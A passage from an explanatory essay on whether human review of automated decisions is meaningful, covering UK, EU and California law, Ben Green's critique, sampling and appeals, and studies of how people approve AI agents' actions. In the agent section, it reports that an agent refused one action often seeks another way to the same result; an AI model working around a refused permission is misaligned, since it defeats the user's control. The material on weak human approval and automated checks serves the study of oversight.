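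The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that organisations are poor judges of whether their own review is real. Most employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that these employers were using the software to make solely automated decisions. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

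These findings are qualitative, and the ICO does not give a rate of token review. But it cites a survey of 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals, 37 percent of whom said they automated rejections entirely. A background-checking company ran the survey, so the figure is only a rough indication.

In the ICO's example of the manager who studies green applicants and glances at red ones, the red rejections are solely automated decisions. Green applicants in the same round may get meaningful human involvement, and whether amber applicants do depends on whether the manager reads their answers. Two applicants for the same job can therefore have different legal rights, and neither can tell which they have. The ICO expects employers either to provide meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

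The ICO also gives an example of a process that passes. A recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and interview responses, weighs the software's recommendations, and can consult other material such as CVs before deciding. This is much better than glancing at a colour, but the example includes no evidence that the recruiter notices wrong scores, so a recruiter who read everything conscientiously and caught no errors would apparently pass too.

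The regulator, the ICO, published more detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a consultation draft on 31 March 2026, and it was still a draft in June. The statutory test applies in the meantime. The ICO plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### California's definition and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulations take a more detailed approach. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must do or have all of the following:

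1. Know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision.
2. Review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. Have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, in areas such as employment, housing, lending, education and healthcare, must comply with the regulations by 1 January 2027. They will have to notify people in advance, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These requirements don't apply to decisions that meet the regulations' definition of human involvement.

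California's definition is easier to apply to a particular file than the British one. The hiring manager fails the second requirement for the red applicants, whatever the job description says, because the manager did not analyse their answers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems rather than determining which decisions count as automated. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

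The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The two may still make the same mistake if both see the software's match first.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

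A company that complies with Article 14 may still break Article 22. The reviewer can approve every refusal without reading the file, even if the developer provides a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working override button.

### What the tests leave out

The table compares the main tests by the five things that a reviewer needs, and adds the reviewer's effect on outcomes.

| Test | Authority | Information | Time | Competence | Independence | Effect on outcomes |
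|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | To change the decision | All the relevant data | Not listed | To change the decision | Not listed | "Actual influence", but no required level |
| Dutch draft guidance (2025) | Real authority to overrule | A system that is clear to the reviewer | Enough to assess the case | As in the EU guidelines | Only through real authority | No rubber stamp, but no required level |
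| UK statute, as the ICO applies it | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Enough to consider whether the output is appropriate | Not listed | To alter the decision | Only through discretion | "Real influence", but no required level |
| California | To make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Not listed | To interpret and use the output | Not listed | Not listed |
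| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard, reverse or stop | The system's capacities and limits | Not listed | Competence and training | Awareness of automation bias, and sometimes a second person | "Effectively" overseen, but no required level |

Every test includes authority and competence, but only the Dutch draft deals directly with time. Independence gets the least attention. A reviewer with formal discretion can satisfy most of these tests even if they see the system's output first or work for the manager who bought the software.

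None of the tests in the table requires an organisation to measure how reviewers affect outcomes. Suppose two benefits officers have the same training and authority, and each spends ten minutes on every file. Both would probably pass every test, even if one caught 70 percent of the software's errors and the other caught 5 percent.

A legal test might also exclude a useful reviewer. In an earlier example, a reviewer who could override the software only by identifying a document that contradicted it reduced errors, while one who could override it for any reason increased them. California requires a reviewer to have authority to change the decision based on an analysis of all the relevant information. The first reviewer might therefore not count as involved, while the second would.

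Legislators have good reasons not to write a catch rate into the law. A court usually has to classify one decision about one person, while a catch rate describes a reviewer's performance across many decisions. A new system has no record from which to calculate a catch rate. A single legal minimum would also be arbitrary, because the break-even point differs from system to system.

Regulators could still accept catch rates as evidence without making them part of the definition. A company in Uber's position could show how often its reviewers caught known errors and how often they overrode correct outputs. Those figures would be far more informative than its internal rules.

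Even a reviewer with every relevant document may not know why the software produced its result. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, cites a 2020 judgment of the Hague District Court, which quoted an official opinion that the human user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system has found a link between facts. A public body that relies on such a system therefore cannot properly justify its decisions, even if the reviewer is good at catching errors.

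### Does the exemption reward token review?

Critics often object that laws like Article 22 encourage what Wagner called quasi-automation. A company can avoid legal duties by adding a human reviewer, and a token reviewer is much cheaper than a real one. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a month. Approving each in 20 seconds takes about 56 hours of staff time, while checking each properly for 12 minutes takes 2,000. If regulators cannot distinguish the two, the company gets the same exemption either way.

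The exemption can also deprive people of an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Amsterdam judgments, criticises the court for limiting the Article 15 right to information to solely automated decisions. An algorithm may be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and the person affected has just as much interest in knowing how the algorithm works. Metikoš argues that the wording of Article 15 also allows a broader reading. The Austrian regulator adopted one in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

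Under the narrow reading, the fourth Uber driver had no established right to the information that the other three won, because this driver had an interview. Uber had told this driver, but not the others, what behaviour led to the deactivation. Even so, a driver who gets an interview may still need to know how the software flagged them for suspected fraud.

The EU guidelines, the UK statute and the Amsterdam judgment all support the view that token review does not legally qualify for the exemption. In practice, though, somebody has to discover that the review was a token. A rejected job applicant does not see the manager glance at a red mark, and few people will take a company to court over it. Proving this is also circular, because people need information to show that a review was a token, but they have a right to that information only if it was. The Amsterdam court reduced this circularity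 by expecting Uber to show what its reviewers did, but the drivers still had to bring the case and appeal.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit-scoring company cannot avoid Article 22 just because someone at a bank signs the refusal. However, the ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another. When an organisation runs its own software, courts will more often have to judge whether its own staff really reviewed the decisions, as they did with Uber.

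A better defence of the exemption is that it rewards companies for real review. A company that owed the same duties whether or not a competent person checked each decision would have less reason to pay for the 2,000 hours. The ICO also regards meaningful involvement as a safeguard in itself. This defence is persuasive for the restriction on automation, which is meant to get a person involved. It does not justify withholding an explanation, because a careful reviewer can still be wrong, and the person affected needs to know the reasons to object.

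Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to use token review by giving people the same rights however much of the decision was automated. When Metikoš was writing, the proposed AI Act gave the people affected no right to an explanation, but Article 86 of the final Act gives them one. It covers significant decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision, so adding a token reviewer does not remove the right. However, the right exists only for the kinds of system the Act lists.

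The UK has reduced the incentive for token review differently, by allowing most automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. An employer can now openly let software reject applicants, so it has less need to pretend that a manager decided. But applicants lose the protection of a general restriction on automated decisions, and an employer that doesn't want to explain its decisions or hear challenges can still use a token reviewer to avoid doing so.

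For companies like Uber, the EU has gone further with a directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers have a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, so a platform cannot avoid giving one by having a reviewer sign the decision. The directive also protects the staff who oversee these systems from dismissal and other reprisals for doing that job, a form of independence that none of the tests in the table mentions. A platform could still employ people who sign whatever the software recommends, but it would gain much less by doing so.

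## What can replace case-by-case review when it cannot work

Policymakers often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents on the subject from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material about controversial American risk-assessment tools. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, and 12 of those let people ask for human intervention after a decision. Another 14 emphasise officials' discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, says its supervisors have "full discretion" over which child welfare calls to investigate, whatever score its software gives. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

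Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The objection is too strong as a general rule, because the bail judges in Dane County imposed less unnecessary cash bail than they would have by following their tool, and Green himself cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the software's errors. But an agency that has never tested its reviewers has no reason to assume they perform as well.

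Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look safe. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green points out that the tool is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court has to decide whether it is good enough to do so.

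Green concludes that if officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it. That is right for the Detroit system but less convincing for software that is accurate on the facts it has, because a reviewer may know something nobody thought to include, such as a claimant's stay in hospital.

### Making the agency justify the system first

Green would make agencies prove their case before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. A housing authority that wanted to use background-check software would have to take these steps:

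1. Check that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning that it would be unacceptable however accurate the software was. Green's examples include facial recognition by police.
2. Decide how much discretion the decision needs. Matching an applicant to a court record needs little, but judging whether an old conviction should still count needs a lot.
3. Establish whether the software is trustworthy. This requires open code and training data, and tests showing that it is accurate and fair at this particular task. The standard rises with the harm a mistake would do.
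4. If staff will oversee the software, test whether they can. The authority would start with cheap experiments on members of the public and then test its own staff in a laboratory.
5. Plan how to monitor the staff afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.
6. Publish all of this and get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

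The second and third steps determine who should decide.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |

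This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run the tests, and makes it harder for its leaders to blame a caseworker later. No policy in the survey required the fourth step. That step is usually a short experiment, which could give too favourable a result because it ends before staff have had weeks to become complacent. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American government, and recommends testing whether staff still notice failures after repeated exposure to the system.

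Public approval also has limits, since a council may approve software that works well for most residents and badly for a few. Green acknowledges that involving the public properly is an unsolved problem. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also wants to ban the most dangerous uses, but would put more responsibility on developers. It found that technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

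### Checking a sample thoroughly

Even an approved system will make mistakes, and staff may not have time to look for them in every case. The benefits officer in the earlier example has three minutes per case, but a proper check takes 12. In a month of 20 working days, the officer has 7,200 minutes for 2,400 decisions. The officer could spend three minutes on every case, or thoroughly check 600 random cases before those decisions take effect while the office releases the other 1,800 automatically.

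Suppose the software makes 240 errors a month. A brief check catches 30 percent of them, all visible in the file, and a thorough check catches 80 percent. Suppose also that 80 of the 240 errors occur because the software treats one-off payments as monthly income, a fault that only the original documents reveal. The random sample will contain about 60 errors, of which the officer catches 48, including 16 caused by this fault. The office then searches the month's other decisions for the same fault and finds the remaining 64.

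| | Brief check of all 2,400 | Thorough check of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in time | 72 | 48 |
| Errors found later | 0 | 64 |
| Errors never found | 168 | 128 |

The brief check stops 24 more errors from taking effect, while the sample leads to 64 late corrections. In the first month, sampling is therefore better if a late correction is worth more than three eighths of a timely one. That is plausible for a small underpayment, which the office can refund, but not when a family has already lost its home.

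Once the developers fix the fault, the software makes 160 errors a month, and the thorough check catches 32 of them, leaving 128. An office that relied on brief checks would not have discovered the fault, so 168 errors a month would still get through. From the second month on, sampling is better even if late corrections are worthless.

These results depend on a shared fault that brief checks miss and the office can search for. If all 240 errors had different causes, the office would find none later, and the brief check would be better. The brief check has to catch at least 20 percent of errors to correct as many in time as the sample does, and a reviewer who has stopped paying attention may not catch that many. The calculation leaves out false overrides and the time the search takes.

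With sampling, 1,800 claimants a month get a decision that no person has considered, so in Europe and the UK the office has to meet the rules on solely automated decisions.

### Setting limits in advance

An organisation can also decide beforehand what the software may do by itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests five criteria for software security that would suit benefits decisions too: the consequences of a mistake, whether anyone can reverse it, how urgent the decision is, whether anyone can reliably check the answer, and whether someone might try to trick the system. An authority might let software pay small emergency grants but require a person for any decision that ends a tenancy. The authority could also make the software stop if it refuses twice as many claims in a day as usual.

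Such limits protect only against problems somebody foresaw. A cap on refusals does not help an applicant whose file contains another person's conviction. Strict limits can also bring back the workload the organisation wanted to avoid. If the hiring software in the earlier example could advance applicants but never reject them, the manager would have to review 800 of the 1,000.

It is reasonable to hold the person who sets the limits responsible for the results, and fairer than blaming a reviewer who had 20 seconds per file. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who sets the terms on which an AI agent acts must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

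### Separate layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight and illustrate them with software that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the software's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer looks for trends across many patients and might notice that the software has become less accurate. The hospital can then restrict it to certain groups of patients, suspend it or have the developers retrain it. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts, for instance by ordering retraining in response to reports from patients.

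The systemic and compliance layers can work even when nobody can check individual outputs quickly enough. However, they mostly protect future patients, because a trend in wrong diagnoses becomes visible only after some patients have received them.

These layers also need evidence that does not depend on the radiologists' corrections, such as thorough checks of a random sample. People in each layer may also leave problems to someone else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found this risk between two people who were both formally responsible for oversight.

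### Appeals and open automation

An appeal gives a person human review only if they ask for it. This concentrates staff time on people who think something is wrong, and they can supply facts the software lacked. But Green objects that it puts the burden on people after the decision has harmed them. Many cannot afford to appeal or do not know they can, and a remedy may take a long time.

Appeals also find only some kinds of error. Suppose that of the 128 errors the sampled check missed, 100 are wrongful refusals and 28 are overpayments. If 20 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and the reviewer recognises 80 percent of the mistakes, appeals correct 16 errors. Nobody appeals against an overpayment, though the office may demand the money back years later.

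An authority can make appeals more useful by stating the facts behind each refusal, accepting appeals by telephone and continuing existing payments until the reviewer has decided. Continuing payments prevents the worst harm from software errors, which matters most for people with no savings, though it costs the authority money when the refusal was correct.

The authority could also stop claiming that a person reviews each decision and openly let the software decide. UK law now generally allows this if the organisation provides safeguards. Green accepts mainly or fully automated decisions when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Checking whether the income on a payslip exceeds a limit is a good candidate for automation.

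With open automation, an authority saves the cost of token review and tells people truthfully how it made the decision, but no one can notice an exception before the decision takes effect. Disclosing the automation does not make the software accurate, and Michigan's MIDAS shows how badly unreviewed software can fail. The authority therefore needs to test the software before launch, keep auditing a sample of its decisions and be able to switch it off.

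### AI agents that ask for approval

An AI agent carries out a task in many small steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask the user to approve individual steps, which is case-by-case review at a pace few people can sustain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

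According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89 percent. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

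Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 commands that the check missed. People might be more careful with their own code than the testers were in a test environment. The experiment also did not measure how often the automated check blocks safe commands. Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

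Being careful about an agent's final product does not make people careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not.

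One alternative is to review several steps together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of single requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often.

Setting rules in advance works only if people are willing to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.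 They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since the seven actions included calling an airport to confirm a flight.

Limits also need to cover the agent's goals, because an agent that is refused permission for one action will often look for another way to get the same result (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose declaring the permitted behaviour in advance and enforcing it with external software that pauses for a person at set points. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She sets rules about confidentiality and which messages must come to her, then inspects the agent's records and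 revises the rules. However, only 20 percent of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Who still gets reasons and a hearing

Catherine Taylor cannot use controls on a whole system to find out why the authority refused her, or to explain that the criminal record belongs to someone else. An audit result does not give the reason for her refusal, and a public meeting about the software may have taken place years before she applied. This is a good argument against replacing individual review with audits alone, but it does not justify token review, which also gives her no reasons and no hearing.

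The table compares the options by the four purposes of review set out earlier.

| Option | Correcting errors | Giving reasons | Respecting dignity | Keeping someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and public review | Keeps out bad systems | For using the system, not for one decision | The public has a say, but the applicant gets no hearing | Agency leaders |
| Thorough check of a sample | In time for the sample, later for shared faults | Only in sampled cases | Only if the checker contacts the person | Whoever must act on the results |
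| Limits set in advance | Prevents foreseen harms | Only what the rule says | No hearing, unless a limit sends the case to a person | Whoever set the limits |
| Systemic and compliance layers | Mostly future errors | No | No | Named staff, if their roles are clear |
| Appeal on request | Only for people who appeal | Yes, if the reviewer explains the result | Yes, but usually after the decision | The reviewer and the agency |
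| Open full automation | Depends on the software | Only if the software's grounds are clear | No hearing, but no pretence of one | The organisation that uses it |

Only appeals reliably give the person affected both reasons and a hearing, but they miss errors that nobody complains about. An authority that stops reviewing every case therefore needs both an accessible appeal and thorough checks of a random sample. For most benefit payments, that combination could work better than a three-minute review of every file.

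Later appeals and reviews of a sample of cases work less well when a mistake is irreversible and the decision needs a lot of discretion, as when officials consider taking a child from its parents. An appeal cannot undo the separation, and reviewing only a sample leaves most families without a hearing beforehand. By default, Green would leave decisions that need this much discretion to people, who would use an algorithm only if research shows that it helps. The agency then has to pay for enough staff to make these decisions properly.
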